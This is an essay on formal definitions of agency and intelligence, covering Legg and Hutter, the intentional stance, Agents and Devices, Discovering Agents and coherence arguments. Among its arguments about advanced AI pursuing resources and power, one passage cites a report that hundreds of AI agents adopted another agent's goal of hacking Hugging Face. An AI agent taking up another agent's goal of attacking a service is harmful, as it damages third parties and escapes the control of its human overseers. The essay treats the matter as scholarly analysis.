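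In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that picking out what is relevant isn't a computation. They distinguish small worlds, in which someone has already defined every object and problem, from the large world in which organisms live. No one can list every feature that might matter in the large world. Relevant features have no property in common (colour matters when picking strawberries but not when lifting a sofa), and there is no general way to infer one from another. An algorithm therefore needs someone to narrow the world down first. If it searched for the relevant features itself, it would need another search to set the limits of the first, and so on without end.

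Jaeger and colleagues also argue that a feature is relevant only to something that has goals, and that only living things have goals of their own, because only they must keep rebuilding themselves or die. They concede that algorithms can mimic this process, but say that no algorithm can capture all of it.

Organisms would also face an endless series of searches if every choice of what to consider required an earlier one. Jaeger and colleagues avoid this problem by appealing to evolution. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison because trial and error over many generations left it with those habits. But training can give a machine habits too, so the problem of endless searches doesn't show that organisms can do something machines can't. That conclusion has to rest on the premise about goals.

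Dennett accepted much of the same evidence without drawing their conclusion. He agreed that vast numbers of everyday facts don't follow from one another, and thought this was why agents must rely on experience. He thought anyone who wants to explain thinking, whether in brains or computers, faces the frame problem.

### A short list of signals can produce endless acts

A defender of the framework can reply that the list of actions doesn't have to include the uses of a screwdriver. A robot arm with seven joints, each of which can turn one way, turn the other way or stay still, has $3^7 = 2{,}187$ possible commands. If it receives ten commands a second, there are about $10^{2004}$ possible one-minute sequences. Some of them drive a screw and others lever the lid off a paint tin, even though whoever listed the commands may never have thought of that use. Similarly, a keyboard with a hundred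 characters is enough to write any letter, recipe or computer program.

According to this reply, it is true that nobody can list the uses of an object, but an agent that can only combine fixed parts isn't limited to uses that someone foresaw.

Roli and colleagues anticipate a similar argument. They compare an algorithm to a set of LEGO bricks, which can form endless structures but only join in certain ways. With sticky tape and a cutter, they say, nobody can define the parts or the ways of joining them in advance. But the comparison seems to favour the framework's defender, because a child who cuts up a brick uses the same muscles as before. The cutter changes what she can achieve with her movements without adding any new ones to the list.

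The reply works better for an individual than for a line of descent. No list of a fish's muscle commands includes flapping a wing, yet some descendants of fish fly. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) defines open-endedness as the capacity to rebuild the variables a system tracks, its ways of measuring them, the parts it acts with and the norms for what counts as doing well. Evolution has changed all of these. One could describe the history of life as a sequence of physical states, but then, as in Orseau and Ring's grid of cells, the formula would no longer contain a list of actions.

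An agent may also have trouble finding an action that is available to it. The coconut robot can already issue the motor commands for cracking a coconut, but it has to find them among an enormous number of useless sequences. Appealing to low-level signals therefore defends the framework as a way of describing intelligent behaviour, but doesn't explain how an agent finds the right behaviour.

### Can a machine learn what is relevant?

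A second reply is that an agent can learn which features tend to matter. If it has seen stones break nuts and kerbs break plates, it can guess that an engine block will crack a coconut, without having to deduce it. This contradicts the premise that an algorithm can't get beyond its starting categories in any way that matters. Roli and colleagues answer that a learning program still has an ontology, which its designers supply implicitly through their choice of data and training goals. But evolution gave humans eyes that respond to a narrow band of light, and people still formed the concept of a radio wave.

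Experiments on unusual uses of objects give the reply some support. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) asked people and language models to replace a missing tool with one of four objects. In a task that involved driving in a nail without a hammer, the right choice was a saucepan. The wrong choices included a screwdriver, which people associate with hammers but which is unsuitable for the job. When told to assess each object separately first, GPT-4o chose correctly 85 per cent of the time, less than one percentage point below the human average. Without that instruction, it scored about 12 points below the human average. Gjerde and colleagues wrote twenty new tasks for the study, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

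Scores were much lower on a harder test, *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026). It gave ten models about 14,000 household problems, each with descriptions of the objects in the room and their parts. The models had to name both the object and the part that would solve the problem, such as the tip of a key for opening a sealed box. On average, they picked the right object 51 per cent of the time, but got both the object and the part right only 19 per cent of the time. The best model got both right 26 per cent of the time. Models did worse on problems that required rarer uses of objects. Newer models may do better.

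To build their test, Qian and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compile some 157,000 uses of about 4,000 objects, then wrote each problem around one of them. A model that chooses a different part gets no credit, even if its idea would work. The researchers tried to remove other workable solutions, but if Roli and colleagues are right that no list of uses is ever complete, some answers marked wrong may be good.

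Language models can also sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) gave thirteen models ten facts about a city and asked which mattered for a walk to the library. One fact was that an apartment building might collapse, and another was that the mimosas were in bloom. Several commercial models scored consistently high on Oka's own scale. The task was much easier than R2D1's, because Oka had already reduced the city to ten facts.

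*Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) describes R3CON, a program built on the same theory of relevance that Jaeger and colleagues use. In the paper's example, the program must find everyone Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there, using evidence scattered through the letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings that make up Bram Stoker's novel. One cutting mentions an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's helm. This detail looks irrelevant until one reads the ship's log, where the captain writes that he plans to tie his hands to the wheel. R3CON summarises what each document contributes to the question, rereads every document in the light of the other summaries, then designs its own table or other structure to hold the evidence. It found all thirteen victims, whereas nine rival systems failed to account for the deaths on the ship. On two sets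 of questions about large document collections, it beat the best rival by 20 and 8 percentage points.

R3CON is evidence against the regress. Jaeger and colleagues assume that an agent must settle what is relevant before it can start to solve a problem, but R3CON starts with a rough idea of what is relevant and improves it while working. However, people gave R3CON the question and the documents, whereas a detective has to decide where to look. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) suggests more broadly that language models work only in static, well-defined settings because they can't keep learning from the new contexts in which people use words.

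### Agents that make their own tools

Some AI agents now add to their own list of actions. *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) describes an agent that can reason, use an existing tool or request a new one. After a request, the system writes and revises the code for the tool, and later merges similar tools and discards others. An earlier agent, Voyager, built a collection of its own programs in a simulated world. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) covers several systems that store their tools and reuse them on later tasks.

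AI agents don't yet make their own tools reliably. The benchmark *Tool-Genesis* (2026) gives models an abstract description of what they need, but no specification of the tool. Even leading models struggled to produce a precise interface or working code in one attempt. Most tests keep the tools and data formats fixed, as *The World Won't Stay Still* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out, so they reveal little about how agents cope when their options change.

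Tool-making agents illustrate the reply based on low-level signals. An agent keeps adding tools to its list, but it writes them all in the same fixed set of characters. Every new novel also recombines the letters of an existing alphabet, so if Roli and colleagues dismissed the new tools as mere recombination, they would have to dismiss new novels too.

Roli and colleagues also say that mathematical insight isn't algorithmic. They cite Andrew Wiles, who compared his work on Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling through a series of dark rooms and finding the light switch in each. The AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is strong evidence against this claim. The system had to set its own subgoals, because a conjecture doesn't come with a list of the intermediate results needed to prove it.

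In all these cases, people set the final goal. Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that only systems that manufacture themselves can set their own goals. Roli and colleagues add that nothing an AI agent does comes from its own internal history. A reader of the LessWrong post *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replies that a language model has plenty of internal history, in the weights it learned in training and the text it is working on. This reply is good if "history" means memory, but Roli and colleagues mean the history of a body that has kept itself going.

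Even if they are right about where goals come from, a machine may still be able to find new uses for things. The coconut robot already has a goal, given to it by someone, but lacks a method. The premise about goals matters more to the question of what an agent should want. Tool-making agents rebuild some of the parts they act with, by López-Díaz and Gershenson's definition, and R3CON chooses some of the variables it tracks, but people still decide what counts as doing well.

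Legg and Hutter's framework also requires a reward rule from the start. Suppose a girl who has never cared about music hears a cello at fourteen and wants to play it for the rest of her life. A reward rule that depends on her history can represent this change by giving no reward for cello practice before she hears the cello and a large reward afterwards. But the rule would have to specify in advance what she would come to want in every life she might have led, and the framework does not explain how she comes to want these things.

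## Can the framework tell an agent from a thermostat?

A reward rule that depends on the whole history can describe a girl whose goals change when she discovers the cello at fourteen, but it can also describe a stone as an agent whose goal is to do exactly what stones do, and which always succeeds. This is the basis of the triviality objection, which holds that if every object perfectly pursues some goal, calling something an agent tells us nothing about it.

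### A goal for everything

The trick of rewarding an agent for following a chosen policy works for any system with a fixed rule. If $\pi(h)$ is what the system does after the history $h$, the utility of an action $a$ is

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The system collects 1 at every step, and no other policy can do better.

A stone on a hillside, for example, stays put until somebody kicks it, then rolls. Its utility function gives 1 for staying put after any history without a kick, and 1 for rolling after a history that ends with one. It gives 0 for things the stone never does, such as rolling uphill. A robot that twitches according to a stored list gets 1 for each twitch on the list. If the robot twitches at random, no reward for particular twitches can make its policy better than every fixed list. But a constant reward makes every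 policy optimal, including the random one.

Legg and Hutter's definitions allow all these rewards, just as they allow a reward for alternating between jazz and folk.

The construction starts with the behaviour and then finds a reward to fit it. If someone fixes the reward first, the framework gives definite answers. For example, if the reward is for keeping a room close to 20 degrees, a working thermostat will score well and a stone will do no better than nothing at all. The triviality objection therefore applies to anyone who argues that a system is an agent because its behaviour maximises some reward or other, but not to people who use the framework to score agents on a task they have chosen.

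### From coherence to goals

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the construction against a popular argument about advanced AI. The argument starts from axioms like those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. An agent that breaks them may be exploited by a money pump, and a very capable agent would presumably notice this and stop breaking them. It would then behave as if it were maximising some expected utility. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, credits Omohundro and Yudkowsky with inspiring this argument. Many people concluded from it that advanced AI will pursue goals and therefore try to gain resources and power.

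Shah objected to the last step. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so knowing that an AI maximises one doesn't tell us how it will behave. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates this with a traveller who pays to get to Paris and then pays to get back. The traveller hasn't been exploited, having wanted to spend time in Paris and then go home. A twitching creature might likewise want exactly the history it gets. Elliott Thornley rejects an earlier step, arguing in *there are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows that agents who don't act like expected-utility maximisers are liable to choose strategies worse than others open to them.

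One reply to Shah is to count only simple utility functions, or only those that score outcomes. Another is to ask what the system would do in situations that never arose. Suppose a robot carries a box from the kitchen to the hall. A utility function that assigns higher utility to the box being in the hall explains this. Now suppose the robot would have carried the box to the kitchen if the box had started in the hall. No preference for one room over the other explains both facts, so unless the robot is indifferent between the rooms, it isn't maximising a utility that depends only on where the box ends up.

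These two restrictions work only together. If we see only one run, we can always give the highest score to the outcome that occurred. If we know what the robot would do in every situation but allow utilities that depend on history, we can reward the robot for moving the box out of its starting room. Scoring only final outcomes also excludes some ordinary goals, such as keeping a promise or spending a weekend in Paris.

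Shah accepts that the original argument works if one assumes that an agent cares about things and that those things are probably simple. But this already assumes that the agent has goals, and Shah's point was that goals don't follow from intelligence.

Grace instead replies that a utility function invented by an onlooker may have nothing to do with what moves the creature. For example, two couples might each be sitting in a parked car. One couple are enjoying each other's company. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are still, but the second couple have a reason to settle their disagreement and will probably drive off.

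Grace also imagines a shopping assistant that offers $5 a week for a gym membership, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It might want this series of purchases. But if it wants a good membership and a low price, and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards. Both the assistant and its makers then have a reason to change how it chooses.

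Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed. A creature that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a taste for one particular sequence of trades. It will then waste less effort working against itself. Grace doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and points out that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

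Shah and Grace agreed on a good deal when they discussed this under Grace's post on the forum LessWrong. Grace distinguished weak goals, which are drives towards something at least some of the time, from strong goals, which involve pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that there is an argument for moving from weak goals to strong ones, but doubted the step from intelligence to weak goals. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an AI Impacts summary that Shah approved, likewise says that an AI with a minimal amount of goal-directedness to begin with faces some pressure towards coherence.

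In the same discussion, Richard Ngo objected that nobody knows which features inside a real machine count as its preferences. He compared expected utility to the health points of characters in video games. Someone designing an artificial liver would learn little from trying to maximize its health points, even though one could prove theorems about health points and real people do die if they suffer enough damage.

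Ngo's objection makes Grace's claim hard to test, but not empty. The two couples differ, and anyone could find out how by listening to them. Grace adds to the framework a prediction about how agents with conflicting preferences will change, and that prediction could be false. We still lack a way to identify those preferences in a machine.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In work that began with *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. To predict a chess computer's next move, one could work out what the electricity will do in its circuits, which is the physical stance. One could use knowledge of how its program is designed to work, which is the design stance. Or one could assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a good move, which is the intentional stance. This last strategy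 doesn't require finding preferences inside the machine, and for most people it is the only practical option.

According to Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), anything counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it is rational. We can apply this practical test without deciding whether the object really has beliefs.

A thermostat is a borderline case. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett explains that taking the intentional stance towards one would mean saying that it closed a switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch would warm it. He adds that such talk is worthwhile when it unites behaviour that a description of the mechanism would not. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different signals, and a physiologist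 might find nothing that these movements have in common, but saying that the animal is looking for food unites them. An ordinary thermostat has only one way to warm the room, so describing its mechanism already unites everything it does.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) considers the intentional stance increasingly useful for AI agents. In July 2026, hundreds of them adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, a goal that came from another AI agent, not a human. That goal would be a better starting point for predicting the agents' next moves than billions of numerical weights. But the paper also calls for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure whether an AI system has either.

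Philosophers disagree about what the usefulness of the intentional stance shows. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats it as good evidence that a system is an intentional agent. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone can't show whether a system is an agent, and that most people would say a thermostat isn't a true agent, since it merely reacts.

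Dennett has an answer to the triviality objection. A utility function that rewards a stone for whatever it does is useless for prediction, because you have to know what the stone will do before you can write the function down. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground is only slightly better, because it doesn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do.

### Which description is shorter?

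In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule for how it responds to its inputs, and an agent by a goal it tries to achieve. Every system can be described both ways, so they compare how well each kind of description predicts the system's behaviour, given the description's length.

Suppose a robot moves around a grid of 16 cells and makes one of four moves in each cell. Recording its move for every cell takes $16 \times 2 = 32$ bits. If the robot always takes the shortest route to the same cell, we could instead describe it as an agent by naming that cell, which takes 4 bits, and supplying a planner, a program that works out the best move towards any goal. This agent description is shorter only if the planner takes fewer than 28 bits, which is unrealistically small for a program. On a grid of 1,024 cells,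 however, recording the moves takes 2,048 bits and naming the goal takes 10, so the agent description is shorter if the planner takes fewer than 2,038 bits.

Most behaviour has no goal that is so easy to name. The small grid has $4^{16}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible tables of moves, but only 16 goal cells. The triviality construction supplies a utility function for a robot with an arbitrary table, but that function has to specify the right move in each cell, which takes the same 32 bits as the table. The planner takes additional bits, so the agent description is longer than the device description. If each extra bit halves a description's prior probability, as in the universal prior, the agent description starts out less probable, and observing the robot can't change the relative odds because both descriptions predict the same moves.

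Orseau and colleagues give the two hypotheses equal probability at the start and use Bayes' rule to update on the behaviour they observe. If $M_g$ is the probability of the observed actions on the hypothesis that the system is an agent, and $M_d$ is their probability on the hypothesis that it is a device, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Both $M_g$ and $M_d$ are averages, one over many possible goals and the other over many possible rules.

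They tested this in a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, through which the experimenter steered a triangle. The device hypothesis says that each move depends only on the previous move and on what is directly in front of the triangle. This gives 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible rules. The agent hypothesis says that the triangle is heading for one of the balloons by the shortest path but sometimes makes a mistake. Their results, converted into odds, were:

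| What the triangle did | Favoured description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | Device | More than 30 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have been enough | Agent | Almost 100,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned back for another | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
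| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The short rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts the wall-follower's movements well, so saying that it wants to avoid walls adds nothing. The triangle that took a roundabout route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent. The balloon was hard to reach, and a rule based on what was in front of the triangle predicted its path even less well than the goal did.

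The result for the triangle that switched goals depends on Orseau and colleagues allowing agents to switch, with a probability of $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. Otherwise, the same path would have favoured the device description by about a trillion to 1. The result for random movement means little, because neither description fits. Both predicted the moves slightly worse than giving each of the four moves a probability of a quarter every time.

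All the odds therefore depend on which goals and rules the observer considers and how much prior weight each receives. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective. They also consider a much longer list of devices, containing every computable rule weighted by simplicity. One device on that list is a planner with a goal built in, so the agent description can be better by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of the planner's program. If devices are penalized for computation time but agents are not penalized for planning, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting the length of an agent's goal twice.

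Their method adds a prior over descriptions to the bare framework. This answers the triviality objection, because a goal that just lists what the system does has no advantage over the list itself. The method also gives sensible results for Dennett's examples. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is clearly an agent by this standard. It reacts to each position without searching ahead, but a mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of seemingly arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

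### Would it act differently if the world did?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that observing what a system does is not enough to tell whether it is an agent. Their example is a rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe. Its behaviour is perfect for an easily stated goal, stopping the flow of water, so it might count as an agent on Orseau and colleagues' approach. They add that comparing description lengths does not help when the behaviour is very simple. If a system only ever makes one choice between left and right, its behaviour takes a single bit to describe, and no goal could make the description much shorter.

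"Discovering Agents" counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy were its actions to have different effects. A rock in a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A company that sets a price to maximise its profit is an agent, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

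$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.3. A real mouse will learn to go right. So will a clockwork mouse that can only go right, and if we watch them under these conditions we can't tell them apart. But if the experimenter moves most of the cheese to the left and lets both mice have some more practice, the real mouse will start going left, and the clockwork one will keep going right and find cheese only 30 per cent of the time.

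The experimenter can also change how slippery the ice is. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm alters one part of the set-up at a time, records which changes affect the mouse's behaviour, and uses the results to identify which variable is a decision and which is the goal behind it. The system must have a chance to find out about each change, because even a person won't adapt to a change they don't know about.

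An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat is an agent only together with the process that created it. The same goes for most policies trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, so it counts as part of an agent, but the finished policy generally no longer changes, so it isn't an agent by itself.

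This verdict conflicts with Orseau and colleagues' view of AlphaGo's policy network. If someone changed the rules so that the player with less territory won, the trained network would keep choosing moves that surround territory. It has a goal in the sense that knowing the goal helps predict its moves, but it can't adapt its play when a different kind of move would achieve that goal. It's useful to know both whether a goal predicts a system's behavior and whether the system can adapt to achieve it, but the word "agent" doesn't have to cover both.

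The bare framework already contains most of what Kenton and colleagues need. A policy says what the agent would do after every history, including histories that could arise only in some other environment. In the Two Coins Game, for example, the player who counts the results and the one who always guesses one head usually make the same guesses unless the coins are biased. Kenton and colleagues add a comparison of what a policy does across environments, instead of looking for a reward it maximises in one of them.

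But passing the test doesn't take much intelligence. An engineer could build a thermostat that adapts to the cooler by checking whether the room gets warmer when its switch closes, and reversing the switch if the room gets colder. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets a stricter standard, which also requires a system to appraise the significance of what it senses. An ordinary thermostat only compares the temperature with a setting, so the paper classes it as a "delegated system" rather than an agent. The adaptive thermostat would presumably fail too, since it has no way to judge whether the temperature matters.

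### How much depends on the observer?

One can score systems by how goal-directed they are instead of sorting them into agents and devices. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures how well a system's behaviour fits the hypothesis that it is pursuing a particular goal. A mouse gets the lowest score for wanting cheese if it wanders at random, and the highest if it always takes the single best route to the cheese.

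In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such score can be objective. Some of their examples are puzzles about formal definitions. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. The measure therefore gives a score of zero for any goal the system can't affect. But they point out that zero is then also the highest possible score, so the score doesn't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't.

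Their more serious objection is that a goal can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or simply something to eat. Replacing the cheese with a nut would distinguish some of these possibilities, but further questions would always remain, such as whether the mouse would accept cheese that it could eat only tomorrow. Experiments therefore never determine a goal completely, but they can still rule some goals out. If the mouse ignores the nut and goes for the cheese, it is not simply looking for something to eat.

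Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a more general argument. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that an observer must make a choice before judging any of the four:

- The boundary. When a person explores a room with a stick, the stick could be part of the person or part of the room.
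- The source of action. A bird seems to be the source of its own flapping, whereas a wall that falls over gets its movement from the wrecking ball. But Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method for finding agents depends on which variables go into the causal model.
- The goal. A broken thermostat that sets the room to 20 degrees whatever happens could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. A reward of zero for everything also fits every possible behaviour, so observers need a further principle to pick out the meaningful goals.
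- Adaptation. A thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes, which is one kind of adaptation. But it always responds to the same temperature in the same way, so one could also call it a fixed rule that never adapts.

Abel and colleagues call a set of these four choices a reference frame, and conclude that a thermostat can be an agent in one frame but not in another. They say their argument is purely philosophical so far, with no formal definition of a frame and no proof.

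Abel and colleagues seem right that the choices are necessary, but calling them arbitrary is a stronger claim. Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, but both are facts, and a simple formula converts one into the other. Nothing comparable yet connects one frame for agency with another. Still, some frames are better than others for a given purpose. Someone repairing a heating system should draw the boundary around the thermostat, and someone asking why houses are warm in winter should include the people who designed and installed it. Abel and colleagues suggest that we could choose a frame by its predictive or explanatory power, which would bring back Dennett's test.

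### Every system has a reading

Simon McGregor, who co-wrote *Agents and Devices* as Simon McGregor McGill, later came to question whether observers can tell agents from other systems in this way. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) imagine a theorist who knows exactly how a system would respond to any inputs but nothing about its insides. The theorist looks for an imaginary environment, with a built-in standard of success, in which the system's behaviour would be the best possible. The environment represents what the system "believes", and success represents what it "wants". Success may happen at any step, and the best behaviour maximises the probability that it happens at least once.

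McGregor and colleagues proved that every system has at least one such reading, though it may be trivial. They also proved that a system's behaviour is the only optimal behaviour in some imaginary environment if and only if the system is deterministic, meaning it always does the same thing after the same history.

For any deterministic system, the triviality construction gives an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour removes any chance of success, so that behaviour is the only optimal policy. A random policy is never the only optimal one, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies and its chance of success is the average of theirs. If the mixture does as well as possible, so does each policy in it. A robot that twitches at random can therefore be interpreted as acting optimally in some environment, but no interpretation makes its behaviour the only optimal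 one.

Every deterministic system behaves exactly like an ideal agent with suitable beliefs and goals, so behaviour alone doesn't set agents apart from other deterministic systems. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), says that it calls into question whether the method in "Agents and Devices" can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle.

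Orseau and colleagues also say that every system can be described as an agent, so the theorem doesn't show that they made a mistake. Their method works by giving some descriptions more weight than others. McGregor and colleagues assign no weights, which they acknowledge is a crucial gap. Their framework can identify all the goals and beliefs that fit a system's behaviour, but not which are more natural or useful. They doubt it would ever be very useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying it believes it must do exactly what it does or fail. The theorem does show that the weights are essential, since behaviour can't settle the question without them.

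Their approach, which they call "as-if" agency, has a different use. It describes the sense in which even a thermostat behaves like an agent, and leaves open whether it truly is one. It can also show how the beliefs attributed to a system should change over time. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at once and entering room X, and otherwise enters room Y. Its sensors can't tell the rooms apart. Pressing button A brings success in X, and button B brings success in Y. The system should always press B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded and the button no longer matters. An observer who expected it to act on the more likely possibility would predict A. To make sense of the system as a rational agent, the observer has to treat it as believing that it hasn't succeeded yet, even though it probably has.

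McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits on memory and computation will help show which readings are better. Even a perfect test for agency would not show how intelligent the agent is. For example, the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon counts as an agent by odds of 940 to 1, even though a short program can find the shortest path through a small grid.

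## Does averaging over all environments measure intelligence?

The agent-environment framework includes tasks that require even less intelligence than finding the shortest path through a small grid. Legg and Hutter point out that an environment that always gives the maximum reward can still have complex relationships between the agent's actions and its observations. The agent will probably never learn to predict its next observation, but it doesn't need to, because even doing nothing is optimal.

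The example separates complexity from difficulty. An environment is complex if the shortest program that computes it is long. It is difficult if even the simplest good way of acting in it is complicated. A casino with a thousand slot machines, each with its own elaborate display but all with the same payouts, is complex but easy. (By this definition Go is easy too, since a short program could play it perfectly by trying every line of play. The definition ignores how long the program would take.)

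Legg and Hutter argue that intelligence lies in performance across a wide range of environments, so success at a single task is weak evidence of it. They point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

### The formula

Their measure, universal intelligence, combines an agent's results in every computable environment into one number:

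$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the universal intelligence of an agent with policy $\pi$, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can't exceed 1. For each environment $\mu$, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward, and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight under the universal prior. The formula multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. The weights sum to at most 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1. Only behaviour counts, so a gigantic lookup table would score as well as a clever program that acted the same way. Nobody can calculate an exact score, because $K$ is uncomputable.

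Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 8 bits. A specialist has mastered the most complex one and earns nothing in the others, while a generalist does fairly well in the two simpler ones:

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 bits | 1/256 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted total | | about 0.004 | about 0.18 |

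The generalist gets 0.15 from the simplest environment, 0.03 from the next and almost nothing from the last. The specialist's perfect result adds only 1/256 to its score.

Adding a 3-bit environment in which every agent earns 1 raises both scores by 1/8, to 0.129 and 0.307. The gap between them stays the same, so an environment that is equally easy for all agents doesn't affect their ranking. It does change the ratio of their scores, which falls from about 46 to about 2.4, so it would be a mistake to read anything into one agent's score being twice another's.

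A weakness of the formula is that, with the same numbers, a different specialist that is perfect in the 2-bit environment and scores zero everywhere else would get 0.25 and beat the generalist. The formula favours breadth only when the many environments an agent can handle have more total weight than the few it can't. In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) compare an agent that solves every problem simpler than 20 bits and none of the harder ones with an agent that does reasonably well on everything. They doubt that the first is more intelligent, though the formula could easily rank it higher.

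An intelligent agent follows Occam's razor, and Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards this on average. The measure will do so only if simple explanations are usually right in the environments that count most, so they give simple environments more weight. They weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor applies to explanations of the whole environment, including parts that don't affect reward.

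Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, objects to giving simpler environments more weight. A predictor looking for a program that explains its data should prefer a shorter one, because the program is its answer. But in an intelligence test the program is a question, and longer questions are harder, so arguably they should count for more. Hibbard concedes that the weights can't keep increasing with complexity, because infinitely many environments must share a finite total weight. The weights must therefore eventually shrink towards zero as complexity grows.

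Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, lists two alternatives to averaging, which are to judge a system by its worst result or by its best. Neither works across all computable environments. One environment always gives no reward and another always gives the maximum, so every agent's worst result is 0 and its best is 1. A measure over the whole set therefore needs some kind of weighting.

### From random guessing to AIXI

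Legg and Hutter couldn't compute any scores, but they argued informally for a ranking of some simple agents. They put an agent that acts at random at the bottom, apart from agents that try to do badly, because it can't exploit even the simplest regularity. A basic learner ranks higher. It keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation, and takes the action with the best record 90 per cent of the time and a random action otherwise.

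The basic learner fails in an environment that gives reward only when the agent changes its action, because its table doesn't include its previous action. A learner that records the last two steps succeeds there and can do everything else the basic learner can, so it ranks higher. A learner that also looks two rewards ahead climbs the playground slide and ranks higher still, and AIXI ranks highest.

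Deep Blue ranks below even the basic learner. It plays chess very well, but chess has little weight in the average because it takes many bits to describe. In almost every other environment, Deep Blue fails to exploit regularities that the basic learner would find.

Most of this ranking agrees with common sense, which is some evidence that the measure captures what people mean by general intelligence. AIXI's position at the top adds no evidence, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to fit AIXI's equations. Deep Blue's low position depends on the assumption that the reference machine has no very short program for chess.

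Legg and Hutter were unsure how people would score on their measure of intelligence. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, so they wondered whether a person would score much higher than some machine learning programs.

### No free lunch

Some critics, including Bruce Edmonds, have argued that no agent can be better than another across all environments. They rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, all optimisation methods perform equally well on average across all finite problems if each problem counts equally.

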